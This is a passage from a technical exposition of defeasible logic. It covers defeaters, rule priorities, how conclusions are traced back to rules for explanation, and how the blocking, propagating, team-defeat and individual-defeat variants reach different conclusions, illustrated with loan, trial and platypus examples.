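The defeater f3 blocks ¬*liable*, but it cannot beat f2 in support of f1, so the logic proves neither *liable* nor ¬*liable*. This leaves the drugged driver's liability undecided, which is not what the law intends. Antoniou and colleagues get the same outcome with a genetically altered penguin that might be able to fly. A defeater blocks the conclusion that it does not fly, but does not restore the rule that birds usually fly.

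Sartor also treats strength differently. The stronger argument wins a rebutting conflict, but an undercutter always succeeds, because the argument it attacks contains nothing against it. In defeasible logic, r3 > d1 is enough to overcome the defeater d1. So d1 resembles a rebutting defeater in its target and in losing to a stronger rule, and resembles an undercutting one only in giving no support to the opposite conclusion.

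### What a priority can compare

The "opposite conclusions" that a priority needs are exactly a statement and its negation. Suppose the lender sends large loans to a manager:

```
t1:  large_loan  ⇒  refer_to_manager
```

If an applicant with a stable income and low debt asks for a large loan, the logic proves both *approve* and *refer_to_manager*. Adding t1 > r1 changes nothing, because the two conclusions are different statements and the rules don't compete. A lender who wants a referral to block approval has to add a rule, such as the defeater *refer_to_manager* ⇝ ¬*approve*. Maier describes two later logics based on Nute's work, NDL and ADL, in which an author can declare any set of statements to be in conflict. Declaring a conflict between *approve* and *refer_to_manager* in those logics would make t1 and r1 compete.

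Priorities are also local in a second sense, which affects how far a reader should trust an explanation that quotes one. They compare the rules that directly produce the two conclusions and ignore the steps before them. Sartor calls this the last-link principle. Suppose the lender has no confirmed record of a default, only a matching name in a list of defaulters:

```
n1:  name_match  ⇒  recent_default
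```

If nothing contradicts the match, the logic proves *recent_default* defeasibly, r2 applies, and the application is refused because r2 > r1. The income and the debt are certain facts and the default is a presumption, but r2 beats r1 as it would if the default were certain. An explanation that cites only r2 and the priority would leave out the weakest step, the inference from the match to the default.

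The ban on cycles is harder to respect than it looks, because a cycle can run through several rules. Take two applicable rules for approval, a1 and a2, and two for refusal, b1 and b2, with these priorities:

```
a1 > b1
b1 > a2
a2 > b2
b2 > a1
```

Every rule for refusal has a superior rule for approval, and vice versa, so by team defeat the logic proves both conclusions. Each priority might look reasonable to the person who wrote it, and no pair of rules is ranked in both directions, so a program has to check the whole list of priorities for cycles, and check it again whenever someone adds a priority. Antoniou and colleagues find no practical loss in banning cycles, because the additional combinations of conclusions that cycles permit do not seem to be useful.

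Finally, the logic never works out a priority for itself. Consider the rule

```
r6:  stable_income, low_debt, recent_default  ⇒  ¬approve
```

Rule r6 has all the conditions of r1 and one more, so a system that always prefers the more specific rule would let r6 win. In defeasible logic, r1 and r6 block each other until somebody writes r6 > r1. Specificity would not have produced the lender's own two priorities, because neither r1 nor r2 contains the conditions of the other, and the same is true of r2 and r3. The lender's priorities, that a default outweighs an income and a guarantor outweighs a default, are judgements about lending. Someone has to make such judgements or, in law, take them from a statute or a court.

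### Rewriting both devices away

Strictly speaking, the logic needs neither defeaters nor priorities. Antoniou and colleagues prove that if a theory's priorities contain no cycles and rank only rules with opposite conclusions, there is a theory without defeaters or priorities that yields the same tagged conclusions about the original literals.

One proof of this is almost trivial, and it shows how little equivalence promises about explanations. Compute everything that the policy yields for one file, then write a rule for each positive result. For the applicant with the recent default, this gives:

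```
→ stable_income
→ low_debt
→ recent_default
⇒ ¬approve
```

These four rules lead to the same conclusions as the full policy and the file. But the only one that supports the refusal applies to everybody. If the applicant then finds a guarantor, the four rules still lead to refusal, whereas the full policy would lead to approval.

Antoniou and colleagues therefore also give transformations that rewrite the rules without first working out the answers. To remove defeaters, they split each statement into two new literals. For *approve*, these are *approve*⁺, which leads to approval, and *approve*⁻, which leads to refusal. Leaving priorities aside, r1, r2 and d1 become:

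```
stable_income, low_debt  ⇒  approve⁺
stable_income, low_debt  ⇒  ¬approve⁻
approve⁺                 ⇒  approve

recent_default           ⇒  approve⁻
recent_default           ⇒  ¬approve⁺
approve⁻                 ⇒  ¬approve

unverified_documents     ⇒  ¬approve⁺
```

The last line represents d1. It can block *approve*⁺, and therefore approval, but it can never produce a refusal because no rule leads from ¬*approve*⁺ to ¬*approve*.

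To remove priorities, they add literals meaning "rule r is overruled", written inf(r) for "inferior". The full transformation makes two copies of each, because a defeater can knock out a rule but cannot fight on behalf of another. Without defeaters the copies behave alike, so one is enough to show how r1, r2 and r2 > r1 come out:

```
stable_income, low_debt  ⇒  ¬inf(r1)
¬inf(r1)                 ⇒  approve
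recent_default           ⇒  ¬inf(r2)
¬inf(r2)                 ⇒  ¬approve
¬inf(r2)                 ⇒  inf(r1)
```

The last line represents the priority. For the applicant with a stable income, low debt and a recent default, the logic proves ¬inf(r2), meaning that r2 is not overruled. This supports both ¬*approve* and inf(r1). But the income and the debt support ¬inf(r1), and with no priorities left, inf(r1) and ¬inf(r1) block each other, so the logic can't prove either. It therefore discards the rule from ¬inf(r1) to *approve* and concludes ¬*approve*.

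The transformations make the logic easier to study and to program because they remove the clause about superior rules from the proof conditions. Once they have run, a literal whose opposite is not certain holds defeasibly when some rule for it applies and every rule against it is discarded. The theory grows moderately, by a factor of 36 at most. Separating certain from defeasible reasoning can triple its size, removing defeaters can triple it again, and removing priorities can quadruple it.

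Maintenance is a bigger problem. Antoniou and colleagues prove that no transformation can remove defeaters from one part of a theory and leave the rest unchanged. In outline, suppose some strict and defeasible rules could replace d1 in any policy, and consider an applicant with unverified documents. In a policy that would otherwise approve, the rules must stop the approval, so one of them must be an applicable rule for ¬*approve*. In a policy that would otherwise refuse, they must let the refusal through, as d1 does, so any rule for *approve* among them must be discarded. But then these rules prove a refusal on their own, which d1 never does. Priorities cause less trouble, because part of a theory can be rewritten alone if, whenever it contains one rule of a priority, it also contains the other. *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics* (2012) compares whole logics by a similar standard,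 based on whether one can still simulate another after someone adds facts or rules.

Lam and colleagues consider ASPIC+'s lack of defeaters (⇝ rules) a minor difference, since a theory can do without them. They make an exception for versions of defeasible logic with obligations, where a defeater may express a permission.

Rewriting the theory harms explanation more than the theorem implies. Antoniou and colleagues grant that priorities let an author represent information more naturally. In the original theory, the refusal rests on the statement that a recent default outweighs a stable income with low debt, which an applicant can understand and contest. In the rewritten theory, the same refusal rests on a deadlock over inf(r1), a symbol that no one at the lender chose and that corresponds to no fact about the applicant. Replacing the symbol with a phrase would not help much, because "the program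 could not establish whether r1 is overruled" is a poor account of a policy that ranks r2 above r1. A program can compute with the rewritten rules, but it should build its explanations from the original ones.

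## How is a conclusion traced back to its rules?

In classical logic, a program can explain a conclusion by listing the facts and rules that lead to it, because adding premises cannot undo it. In defeasible logic, that list is not enough. For example, an applicant with a stable income and low debt gets approval through r1. If the lender adds a recent default to the file, the same facts still lead through r1 to *approve*, but the lender refuses. The chain of support is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain why approval follows in only one.

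The difference is that r2's condition is not met until the default is added to the file. An explanation of an approval must therefore also include the reason each rule against approval failed.

### The full trace of an approval

Take the applicant with a stable income, low debt, a recent default and a guarantor. The ten-line proof of this approval starts with the facts, which is convenient for checking. A reader who wants to know why the lender approved will prefer to start with the conclusion:

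```
+∂ approve
   SUPPORT
      r3 applies      stable_income (fact), guarantor (fact)
   THE OPPOSITE IS NOT CERTAIN
      ¬approve is not a fact; its only strict rule, s1,
      needs under_18, which is not certain
   ATTACKS
      s1 discarded    under_18: not a fact, no rule for it
      r2 applies      recent_default (fact)
                      beaten by r3, because r3 > r2
      d1 discarded    unverified_documents: not a fact, no rule for it
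```

Rules s1 and d1 fail because each has a condition that is not met. Rule r2's condition is met, but a higher-priority rule overrides it. The default therefore did count against the loan, and only the guarantor outweighed it. If the guarantor withdraws, the lender will refuse the applicant.

Every condition in this policy is a fact, so all the attacks are on the conclusion itself. In a longer derivation, each intermediate conclusion has opponents of its own. Avguleas, Gkirtzou and colleagues (2008), in *Visualization of Proofs in Defeasible Logic*, use part of the fee guidelines of Griffith University in Australia, which charged overseas students one fee (FPOS) and other students another (HECS):

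```
h1:  student, overseas            ⇒  pays_FPOS
h2:  student, overseas, exchange  ⇒  ¬pays_FPOS
h3:  student                      ⇒  pays_HECS
h4:  student, pays_FPOS           ⇒  ¬pays_HECS

h4 > h3
```

Sofia is an overseas student, so h1 gives *pays_FPOS* and h4 then gives ¬*pays_HECS*. Only h3 opposes this conclusion, and h4 overrides it. But h2 attacks the earlier conclusion, *pays_FPOS*, and fails only because nothing in the file makes Sofia an exchange student. If she were one, h1 and h2 would block each other, h4 would no longer apply, and Sofia would have to pay HECS. A trace that listed only the attacks on the final conclusion would omit h2, and with it the fact that could reverse the result.

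### Recovering a proof from a finished computation

A program that computes a whole extension produces a set of tagged literals, but no separate proof of any of them. In 2023, Pasetto, Cristani and colleagues published a method for recovering these proofs in *Extraction of Defeasible Proofs as Explanations*. They built it for Houdini, a defeasible logic reasoner written in Java, which works forwards from the facts and applies every rule it can. The result is a single graph that combines the derivations of all the literals, and the method extracts the part that belongs to one conclusion.

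1. During the computation, the program gives each literal a number, its derivation depth, which records when it first derived the literal. Facts get 0.
2. When a rule yields a literal, the program draws an edge to that literal from each of the rule's conditions and labels the edge with the rule's name.
3. To explain a literal, the program starts from it and follows the edges backwards, but only to literals with a lower number. It keeps these edges and their labels.

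The numbers fall with every step, so the walk must end, and it ends at facts. Without them, a program could go round in circles. Suppose the lender's policy also has these rules:

```
g1:  signed_guarantee  ⇒  guarantor
g2:  guarantor         ⇒  second_payer
g3:  second_payer      ⇒  guarantor
```

An applicant's file contains *stable_income* and *signed_guarantee*. Both get 0, *guarantor* gets 1, and *second_payer* and *approve* both get 2. Walking back from *approve*, the program reaches *guarantor*. It follows the edge from *signed_guarantee*, because that fact has a lower number than *guarantor*, and ignores the edge from *second_payer*, which has a higher number. The program therefore never enters the loop from *guarantor* to *second_payer* and back.

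The restriction excludes nothing that the proof needs, because a program can conclude a literal only after it has derived the conditions of the supporting rule and of every rule that beats an attacker. All of these conditions therefore have lower numbers.

This argument holds only if the numbers follow the order of derivation. Pasetto and colleagues also give a formula that can break this order. It makes a literal's number one more than the highest number among the conditions of the rule that produced it. If *low_debt* and *recent_default* are added to the file above, *approve* can be derived only after *guarantor*, because only r3 beats r2. But if the program credits the approval to r1, whose conditions are both facts, the formula gives *approve* the number 1. *guarantor* also has the number 1, so the walk skips the edge between them, and the extracted proof no longer shows why the default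 didn't block approval. The printed algorithm also has a smaller error, which is that it starts one step behind the target and never adds the edges that lead into it. Starting at the target fixes this.

Numbering the literals doesn't increase the time needed to compute the extension. The walk back takes at most O(n²·m) steps, where n is the number of literals and m the number of rules, because an edge can join any of n² pairs of literals and carry up to m labels. Maher's algorithm computes every conclusion in linear time, so the worst-case bound for explaining one conclusion grows faster than the time needed to find them all. In most policies, though, a literal has edges from only a few others.

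Pasetto and colleagues argue briefly that the extracted graph is correct and contains no cycle. A cycle would need two literals that each have a lower number than the other, which is impossible. They omit the proof of a supporting lemma, that every derivation contains a non-circular derivation, because they regard it as straightforward. They also state that the extracted proof has minimal depth, meaning that no other proof gets from the facts to the conclusion in fewer layers. They do not prove this, for lack of space.

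The minimal-depth result needs at least one assumption about the order in which the program applies rules. Suppose a conclusion follows from a fact by one rule, and also from the same fact through a chain of three. A program that works in rounds, deriving everything it can from the facts before moving on, finds the one-rule proof first. A program that follows the chain first gives the conclusion a high number and then skips the one-rule proof as a repetition, so it extracts the longer proof.

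A shallow proof also does not necessarily have the fewest reasons. In their version of the platypus example, the animal gives milk, has fur and is warm-blooded, which are reasons to conclude that it is a mammal. It also lays eggs, has venomous spurs and has a bill, which are reasons against. Milk outranks eggs, fur outranks venom, and warm blood outranks the bill, so the extracted proof has three rules for *mammal*. But fur and warm blood together imply that the animal regulates its temperature, which outranks both the venom and the bill, so milk and temperature regulation would be enough. The method does not choose this smaller team because temperature regulation takes a further step to derive and has the same number as *mammal*.

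### What a trace can leave out

Pasetto and colleagues chose to display only the chains that end in the conclusion, and to leave out the chains that attack it. For each attacker that applied, the proof contains the rule that beat it, but not the attacker. One of their examples shows what the reader loses (the letter e keeps its rules apart from the lender's):

```
facts:  a, b, c

e1:  a  ⇒  p
e2:  b  ⇝  ¬p
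e3:  c  ⇒  p
e4:  c  ⇒  ¬p

e1 > e4
e3 > e2
```

The logic proves p. Rule e1 beats e4, and e3 beats the defeater e2. The tree in the paper has two branches:

```
+∂ p
   e1  from  a (fact)
   e3  from  c (fact)
```

p needs both a and c, although the picture seems to give two separate reasons for p, either of which would be enough. If c is false, e3 and e4 no longer apply, but e2 still does and e1 does not outrank it, so p no longer follows. If a is false, nothing beats e4, so again p does not follow. The algorithm would produce the same picture for a theory that contained only e1 and e3, where a or c alone would be enough. The picture leaves out e2 and the fact b, so the reader cannot see why e3 is needed.

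Two more lines would put this right:

```
   e2 applies   b (fact)   beaten by e3, because e3 > e2
   e4 applies   c (fact)   beaten by e1, because e1 > e4
```

The omission would be worse in the loan case. For the applicant with the default and the guarantor, the extracted graph would contain the income, the debt, the guarantor, r1 and r3, but not the recent default that made the guarantor necessary.

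Researchers in answer set programming, a related formalism without built-in priorities, choose differently what to include in an explanation. The survey *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* (2018) describes attack trees, in which each node holds an argument. The tree lists every attacking argument below an argument that succeeds, but only one successful counterattack below an argument that fails. This makes sense for defeasible logic too, because a conclusion has to survive every attack, but one answer to each attack is enough. An attack tree can be infinite, because two arguments can keep attacking each other, whereas a defeasible proof is always finite.

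It is harder to decide whether an explanation should include attackers that never applied. In the proof trees that Maier gives for NDL, one of the later logics in Nute's line, a node can carry a plus or a minus, so the failure of an opposing rule appears in the tree like any other step. The definitions by Pasetto and colleagues leave these failures out. For the applicant with only a stable income and low debt, their tree shows the two facts and r1, but not that the approval also depends on there being no default in the file. A manager who later hears of a default would not learn from the tree that it matters. But a policy may contain hundreds of rules against approval, and listing every one that did not apply would make the rest of the explanation hard to find.

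A program can store the full trace and display a shorter version. The shorter version should still include every attacker that applied, with the rule and the priority that beat it. It can drop discarded attackers, except where nobody checked the missing condition. For example, it can drop the line on *under_18* if the lender has the applicant's birth date, but the line on *recent_default* is worth keeping if no one has looked up the credit record.

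### Answering "why not?"

A refused applicant usually wants to know why the lender did not approve. The tag −∂ has a derivation of its own, so the logic can answer this as directly as it answers "why?". For the applicant with a stable income, low debt and a recent default:

```
−∂ approve
   APPROVAL IS NOT CERTAIN
      approve is not a fact, and no strict rule concludes it
   BLOCKING RULE
      r2 applies      recent_default (fact)
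   NO RULE FOR APPROVAL BEATS IT
      r1 applies      but r1 is not superior to r2
      r3 > r2         but r3 is discarded
                      guarantor: not a fact, no rule for it
```

This trace shows the blocking rule and the missing fact. The applicant can see that the default was decisive because the income and debt could not outweigh it, and that a guarantor would have outweighed it.

The other kinds of failure have shorter traces. If the file contains only *stable_income*, nothing opposes approval, but r1 lacks *low_debt* and r3 lacks *guarantor*, so the trace consists of those two missing facts. If the applicant is under 18, the trace consists of s1 and the applicant's age.

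A correct answer to "why not?" can still mislead, because −∂ requires less than +∂. A program must deal with every opposing rule to prove approval, but it needs only one unbeaten opposing rule to prove that approval fails. Suppose the applicant with the default also has unverified documents. A derivation that names r2 is complete without mentioning d1. If the applicant then finds a guarantor, r3 beats r2, but d1 still blocks the approval. Similarly, a derivation can discard a rule by naming one missing condition, even if several are missing. A program meant to help the applicant should therefore list all the obstacles.

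The method of Pasetto and colleagues does not cover these questions, because it defines proof trees only for literals that the theory proves and leaves the number of an unproved literal undefined. No method can help when circular rules leave a literal with neither tag, as happened to *approve* when the lender's two branches copied each other's warnings.

Answer set programming has a counterpart to the blocking rule. In an example from *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation* (2014), a literal a is not in an answer set because a derivation of b attacks it. The derivations of a and of a third literal, c, attack b, but the derivation of b defends itself against both, so its attack on a succeeds.

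### Programs that store and display the proof

The first programs to produce such traces came from work on the Semantic Web, a project to publish data that software can reason with. Its designers expected software to combine rules and data from many sources, so users would need reasons to trust the answers. In *Proof Explanation in the DR-DEVICE System*, Bassiliades, Antoniou and Governatori extended a reasoner called DR-DEVICE to write one file with its conclusions and another with their proofs. The proofs are in XML, a text format of nested, labelled elements, so another program can check them.

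For each defeasible conclusion, the file records the supporting rule, the grounds for that rule's conditions, the grounds for holding that the opposite is not certain, and a list of attacking rules with the reason why each is blocked. The paper illustrates this with a man called Antonis:

```
w1:  wins_lotto  ⇒  rich
w2:  paid_well   ⇒  rich
w3:  owns        ⇒  ¬rich
w4:  gambles     ⇒  ¬rich

w1 > w3
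```

The program concludes that Antonis is rich. The trace lists w1 as the supporting rule and the lottery win as a fact. It marks w3 as blocked by the superior rule w1, and w4 as blocked because *gambles* is unproved. This trace has the same structure as the loan trace above, including the attackers.

The trace in this example can also mislead readers about why a rule failed. The paper lists *owns* among the facts, but the data file printed with it sets *owns* to false for Antonis. On that data w3 could not apply, yet the trace reports that w3 failed because w1 defeated it. The proof conditions permit this, but a reader would conclude that something Antonis owns had counted against him. A trace should report that an attacking rule was beaten only if that rule applied.

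*Proof explanation for a nonmonotonic Semantic Web rules language* (Antoniou, Bikakis and colleagues, 2008) describes a second system, which builds explanations from the search record of XSB, a logic programming system. XSB runs a metaprogram, a logic program that contains the proof conditions of defeasible logic and treats the user's rules as data. When the user asks about a literal, XSB records every path it tries, successful or not. The system prunes this record to the parts needed for the proof and writes the result in XML. For a literal that fails, the file can contain the blocked rules, a proof that the opposite is certain, or an undefeated opposing rule. The format has elements for strict and defeasible rules but none for defeaters, so it could not mark d1 as a rule that only blocks.

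XSB can answer "why not?" more fully than DR-DEVICE. XSB works backwards from the question and tries every rule for it, so each failure leaves a record. DR-DEVICE works forwards from the facts, and a rule with an unmet condition never fires. Kontopoulos, Bassiliades and Antoniou (2011), in *Visualizing Semantic Web proofs of defeasible logic in the DR-DEVICE system*, explain that DR-DEVICE can therefore give chains of reasons for a failure caused by a conflict between rules, but not for one caused by an unmet condition. They accept this limit because it makes proofs faster to produce and because users have most trouble with conflicts. Those reasons are fair for someone debugging a set of rules, but a refused applicant may care more about the unmet condition. If the policy contained g1, the useful answer would be that there is no guarantor because there is no signed guarantee.

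Several tools turn the XML, which is meant for machines, into something people can look at. Avguleas and colleagues draw the XSB system's proofs as graphs, with rectangles for literals and circles for rules, and put each part on its own tab. For Sofia, one tab shows the chain from h1 to h4, another shows that h2 lacks a condition, and a third shows h4 overriding h3. The priority appears only as a sentence at the top of that tab.

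Kontopoulos and colleagues built a fuller tool, VProofH, which displays a DR-DEVICE proof as a tree, a graph and text at the same time. Selecting a rule in the tree or the graph updates the other views. In the tree, literals that are certain are green, those that hold defeasibly are yellow, and those the program could not prove are red. When two rules are at the same level, the superior one appears in larger type. The graph uses a different kind of connection for each type of rule and another for priorities. The text shows the selected rule in a compact notation.

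They compared the three forms of display on the basis of existing surveys, typical tools and, for the features special to defeasible logic, their own experience of using and teaching it:

| | Tree | Graph | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copes with large proofs | high | low | high |
| Information overload | low | high | medium |
| Readability | high | medium | medium |
| Shows how the parts relate | low | high | low |
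| Shows priorities | low | high | low |
| Shows blocked rules | low | high | medium |

The text display shows most clearly why a traditional trace of a program's steps falls short. Its example has the same structure as Sofia's. John is an employee who works overtime, so he gets overtime pay, and employees with overtime pay normally get no bonus. A traditional trace lists the two facts, the rule that gives overtime pay, and the rule that denies the bonus. It omits the rule that employees normally get a bonus, which applied but was overridden, and the rule that new employees get no overtime pay, which did not apply because one of its conditions was not met. Bassiliades and colleagues note that such a list of fired rules was enough for early expert systems. In defeasible logic, it leaves out the attacks on the conclusion.

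Contested conclusions also take the longest to draw. Kontopoulos and colleagues timed VProofH on artificial theories. A simple chain of 500 rules loaded in about 0.8 seconds. Theories in which teams of rules oppose each other took 5.9 seconds at size 10, the smallest tried, and 11.4 seconds at size 100. The paper gives no times for them at 500 or 1,000. VProofH marks priorities by font size, but almost all of the people who tested it asked for a separate list of which rule outranks which.

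## Do all defeasible logics reach the same conclusions?

A trace shows the rules, facts and priorities behind a conclusion, but it does not justify the proof conditions used to reach it. The conditions set out earlier belong to the standard logic. Other defeasible logics accept the same theories but apply different conditions, so the same theory can lead to different conclusions, each with a complete and faithful trace.

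### A verdict that depends on the logic

The usual example is a criminal trial. One piece of evidence suggests that the defendant is responsible, another, equally reliable, suggests the opposite, and the law presumes innocence:

```
facts:  evidence_A, evidence_B

k1:  evidence_A   ⇒  responsible
k2:  evidence_B   ⇒  ¬responsible
k3:  responsible  ⇒  guilty
k4:               ⇒  ¬guilty

k3 > k4
```

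The priority lets proof of responsibility override the presumption of innocence. Without the priority, even uncontested evidence of responsibility would only produce a tie between k3 and k4.

Here *responsible* is ambiguous, meaning that there are reasons for it and for its opposite, and no priority settles the matter. Every logic in this family agrees that neither *responsible* nor ¬*responsible* follows. They disagree about *guilty*. The standard logic is ambiguity blocking: it confines the conflict to the literal where it arose. Its trace ends in ¬*guilty*:

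```
+∂ ¬guilty
   SUPPORT
      k4 applies       no conditions
   THE OPPOSITE IS NOT CERTAIN
      guilty is not a fact, and no strict rule concludes it
   ATTACKS
      k3 discarded     responsible: k1 applies, but k2 also applies,
                       and k1 is not superior to k2
```

An ambiguity propagating logic lets the doubt about *responsible* spread to whatever depends on it. Its defeasible tags are +δ and −δ:

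```
−δ ¬guilty
   ¬guilty IS NOT CERTAIN
      it is not a fact, and no strict rule concludes it
   BLOCKING RULE
      k3 has support   responsible: k1 applies,
                       and no superior rule beats k1
   NO RULE FOR ¬guilty BEATS IT
      k4 applies       but k4 is not superior to k3
```

This logic also proves −δ*guilty*, because *responsible* is unproved, so it reaches no verdict. Neither trace contains a mistake, and both come from the same theory. A reader who knows the rules but not the policy could not have predicted which trace the program would print. The first trace also doesn't explain to that reader why unrefuted evidence counts for nothing against k4.

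### What an attacker needs

The difference comes from one clause. In the standard logic, a proof can dismiss an attacking rule by showing that one of its conditions is not provable. In the propagating logic, it must show that one of the conditions lacks even support, written −σ:

```
(2.3.1)  standard logic:      ∃a ∈ A(s): −∂a ∈ P
         propagating logic:   ∃a ∈ A(s): −σa ∈ P
```

The rest of the condition for +δ is the condition for +∂ with the tags exchanged. A supporting rule still needs fully proved conditions, so the change makes a conclusion easier to attack without changing how hard it is to support.

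Antoniou and colleagues describe support as a chain of reasoning that would establish the literal if nothing conflicted with it. They exclude rules that a superior rule has beaten. Lam and colleagues state the condition as follows:

```
Add +σq to P if either
  (1)  +Δq ∈ P, or
  (2)  −Δ∼q ∈ P, and ∃r ∈ Rsd[q] such that
       (2.1)  ∀a ∈ A(r): +σa ∈ P, and
       (2.2)  ∀s ∈ R[∼q] either
              ∃a ∈ A(s): −δa ∈ P, or not s > r
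```

Two opposite literals can both have support, as *responsible* and ¬*responsible* do at the trial.

The lending policy as first written gives the same answer under either policy, because all its conditions are plain facts and nobody disputes them. Now let the default rest on a matching name, and let the applicant's bank deny it:

```
n1:  name_match   ⇒  recent_default
n2:  bank_letter  ⇒  ¬recent_default
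```

The applicant has a stable income and low debt, and the file contains both the match and the letter. The standard logic discards r2 because *recent_default* is unproved, so it approves the loan. In the propagating logic, *recent_default* has support, so r2 can attack r1, which does not outrank it. Neither approval nor refusal can be proved, since r2 cannot establish a conclusion from an unproved condition. If the lender adds n2 > n1, the bank's letter removes the support for the default and both logics approve the loan. Both also approve it if there is a guarantor, because r3 outranks r2.

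### Which policy is right?

Antoniou and colleagues recommend propagation where a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences, because it yields fewer conclusions. They also cite Lynn Stein, who argued in 1992 that blocking produces an unnatural pattern of conclusions in networks of this kind. In their example, somebody is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, so *pacifist* is ambiguous. Pacifists are usually antimilitary, while Republicans are usually football fans, who usually are not antimilitary. The blocking logic concludes that this person is not antimilitary, based only on their being a football fan.

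But with propagation, one weak rule that nobody has ranked can block every conclusion downstream of it. A lender who matches names carelessly would leave many creditworthy applicants without an answer until someone ranked the bank's letter above the name match.

Lam and colleagues ask whether a court can say that the defendant is not guilty beyond reasonable doubt when nobody has refuted the evidence of responsibility. The answer depends on what ¬*guilty* means. If it means "acquitted", a criminal court needs only the prosecution's failure to prove guilt, which both logics express as −∂*guilty* or −δ*guilty*. If it means "shown to be innocent", the blocking logic's conclusion is too strong.

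Law also applies different standards of proof to different questions. *Annotated Defeasible Logic* gives the example of a person who injures somebody weaker and claims self-defence. The person's greater strength suggests that the injury was unjustified, the alleged threat suggests that it was justified, and nobody can tell whether the threat was real. A credible argument that the injury was unjustified is enough for civil liability, but criminal liability requires proof that it was unjustified, so the person is liable only in the civil case.

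Thomas Gordon and Douglas Walton had defined such standards with weights and thresholds. Governatori argued in 2011 that some of their definitions gave counterintuitive results, and matched the standards to proof tags instead:

| Standard of proof | Tag |
|---|---|
| Substantial evidence | +σ |
| Preponderance of evidence (the usual civil standard) | +∂ |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | +δ |

On this account, blocking and propagating are both correct, for different questions.

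### Winning alone or as a team

The variants also differ in whether several rules can together defeat the rules that oppose a conclusion. In the standard logic, the platypus is a mammal because m1 beats m3 and m2 beats m4. Under individual defeat, a single supporting rule must be superior to every attacking rule that cannot be discarded, so clause (2.3.2) becomes r > s, where r is that supporting rule. Neither m1 nor m2 is superior to both m3 and m4, so the logic concludes neither *mammal* nor ¬*mammal*. Its tags are written with a star, as in −∂\**mammal*.

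Lam and colleagues give a case in which team defeat looks natural. A crusader's general and bishop order him to kill, but his captain and priest forbid it. The general outranks the captain, and the bishop outranks the priest. Each prohibition is overridden by a higher authority of the same kind, and it would be odd to require that the general also outrank the priest.

Individual defeat sounds like the more cautious policy, but it can prove things that team defeat does not. Suppose that mammals usually bear live young, and that animals in general do not:

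```
m5:  mammal  ⇒  live_young
m6:          ⇒  ¬live_young

m5 > m6
```

With team defeat, the logic proves that the platypus is a mammal, so m5 beats m6 and the conclusion is *live_young*. With individual defeat, the logic cannot prove *mammal*, so m5 does not apply and the conclusion is ¬*live_young*. The two logics therefore contradict each other. The second conclusion is correct, but it follows only because the logic cannot prove that the platypus is a mammal.

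### How the four variants compare

The two choices are independent, so they give four logics, which researchers name by their tags:

| | Team defeat | Individual defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity blocking | ∂ (standard) | ∂\* |
| Ambiguity propagating | δ | δ\* |

One defeasible logic is *stronger* than another if it proves more from the same theory. *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics* sets out the known order. δ and ∂\* both prove everything that δ\* proves, and ∂ proves everything that δ proves. Neither ∂ nor ∂\* proves everything that the other does, as the platypus example shows.

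The standard logic (∂) and its propagating counterpart (δ) never contradict each other, because everything provable under δ is also provable under ∂. A program could run both and flag each conclusion that holds only under ∂. For the applicant with the disputed default, the lender would see from the flag that the approval depends on ignoring an unresolved conflict.

*Expressiveness* concerns whether an author can rewrite a theory for another logic and keep its conclusions. The two theories must still reach the same conclusions when the same facts are added to both, and the rewritten theory's size must be at most polynomial in the size of the original. For example, to imitate individual defeat in a logic with team defeat, Maher gives each rule its own private conclusion and a copy of every opposing rule. The rule must overcome all these copies alone to establish its private conclusion, and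 a strict rule then derives the real conclusion from the private one.

By this measure, as Maher showed in *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics II* (2013), all four logics are equally expressive. Team and individual defeat remain equal even when people may add rules as well as facts. Blocking and propagation do not, and the proof is short. Start with two rules, ⇒ p and ⇒ ¬p, and let somebody add three more:

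```
⇒ ¬p
⇒ q
¬p ⇒ ¬q
```

In a blocking logic, p is still ambiguous, so the last rule fails and q follows. A rewritten theory for a propagating logic would also have to yield q. Since no priority ranks the two rules about q, this requires that ¬p lack support. But the added rule ⇒ ¬p has no conditions, and the rewritten theory cannot contain a priority over a rule added later. So ¬p always has support, and q never follows. A similar argument rules out the reverse translation. If a lender keeps adding rules to its policy, it therefore cannot convert the policy once from one treatment of ambiguity to the other and expect the answers to keep matching.

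### Mixing policies in one theory

The trial needs both policies as soon as the law compensates people who were wrongly accused:

```
k5:  ¬guilty  ⇒  compensation
k6:           ⇒  ¬compensation

k5 > k6
```

A purely blocking logic proves ¬*guilty* and concludes that compensation is due to someone who hasn't been shown to be innocent. In a purely propagating logic, the doubt extends to compensation as well, so the logic reaches no conclusion about either guilt or compensation. The sensible conclusion is that no compensation is due, but neither logic proves it.

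In annotated defeasible logic, an author can attach a proof tag to each condition of a defeasible rule. Here one annotation is enough:

```
k5:  δ ¬guilty  ⇒  compensation
```

The condition now requires a proof of ¬*guilty* under the propagating policy. That proof fails, so k5 does not apply, and the standard logic concludes ¬*compensation* from k6. A rule's author can also mark a condition as free, so that it uses the policy of whatever logic is evaluating the rule's conclusion. Another marker, "fail", requires showing that a literal cannot be proved.

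Making an annotation stricter can change which conclusions follow, not just reduce their number. Compensation is awarded if k5 uses ∂ and denied if it uses δ. Governatori and Maher point out that these effects follow no regular pattern, so anyone writing a theory has to check how each annotation affects the whole of it. They prove that a program can compute all the conclusions in quadratic time and conjecture that linear time is enough.

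The annotations help with explanation because they move the policy from the program into the theory. A trace can then show that k5 failed because ¬*guilty* did not meet the standard of proof specified in k5, and a lawyer can object to that standard just as they could to any other part of the rule.

### Arguments in place of proofs

Many researchers describe the same reasoning as a contest between arguments. An argument is a tree of rules with facts at the leaves and a conclusion at the root. The trial has four, apart from the bare facts:

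```
A1:  evidence_A ⇒ responsible
A2:  evidence_A ⇒ responsible ⇒ guilty
B:   evidence_B ⇒ ¬responsible
C:   ⇒ ¬guilty
```

An argument can attack another at its conclusion or at an earlier step, so B attacks A2 as well as A1. An attack that still succeeds once priorities are compared is called a defeat. A1 and B defeat each other, B defeats A2, and A2 defeats C because k3 outranks k4.

In 1995, Phan Minh Dung showed how to evaluate such a contest using only which arguments defeat which. In his grounded semantics, one first accepts the arguments that nothing defeats. One then adds every argument whose defeaters are all defeated by accepted arguments, and repeats this step until there are no more to add. At the trial, each of the four arguments has a defeater, so none is accepted and no conclusion about guilt follows.

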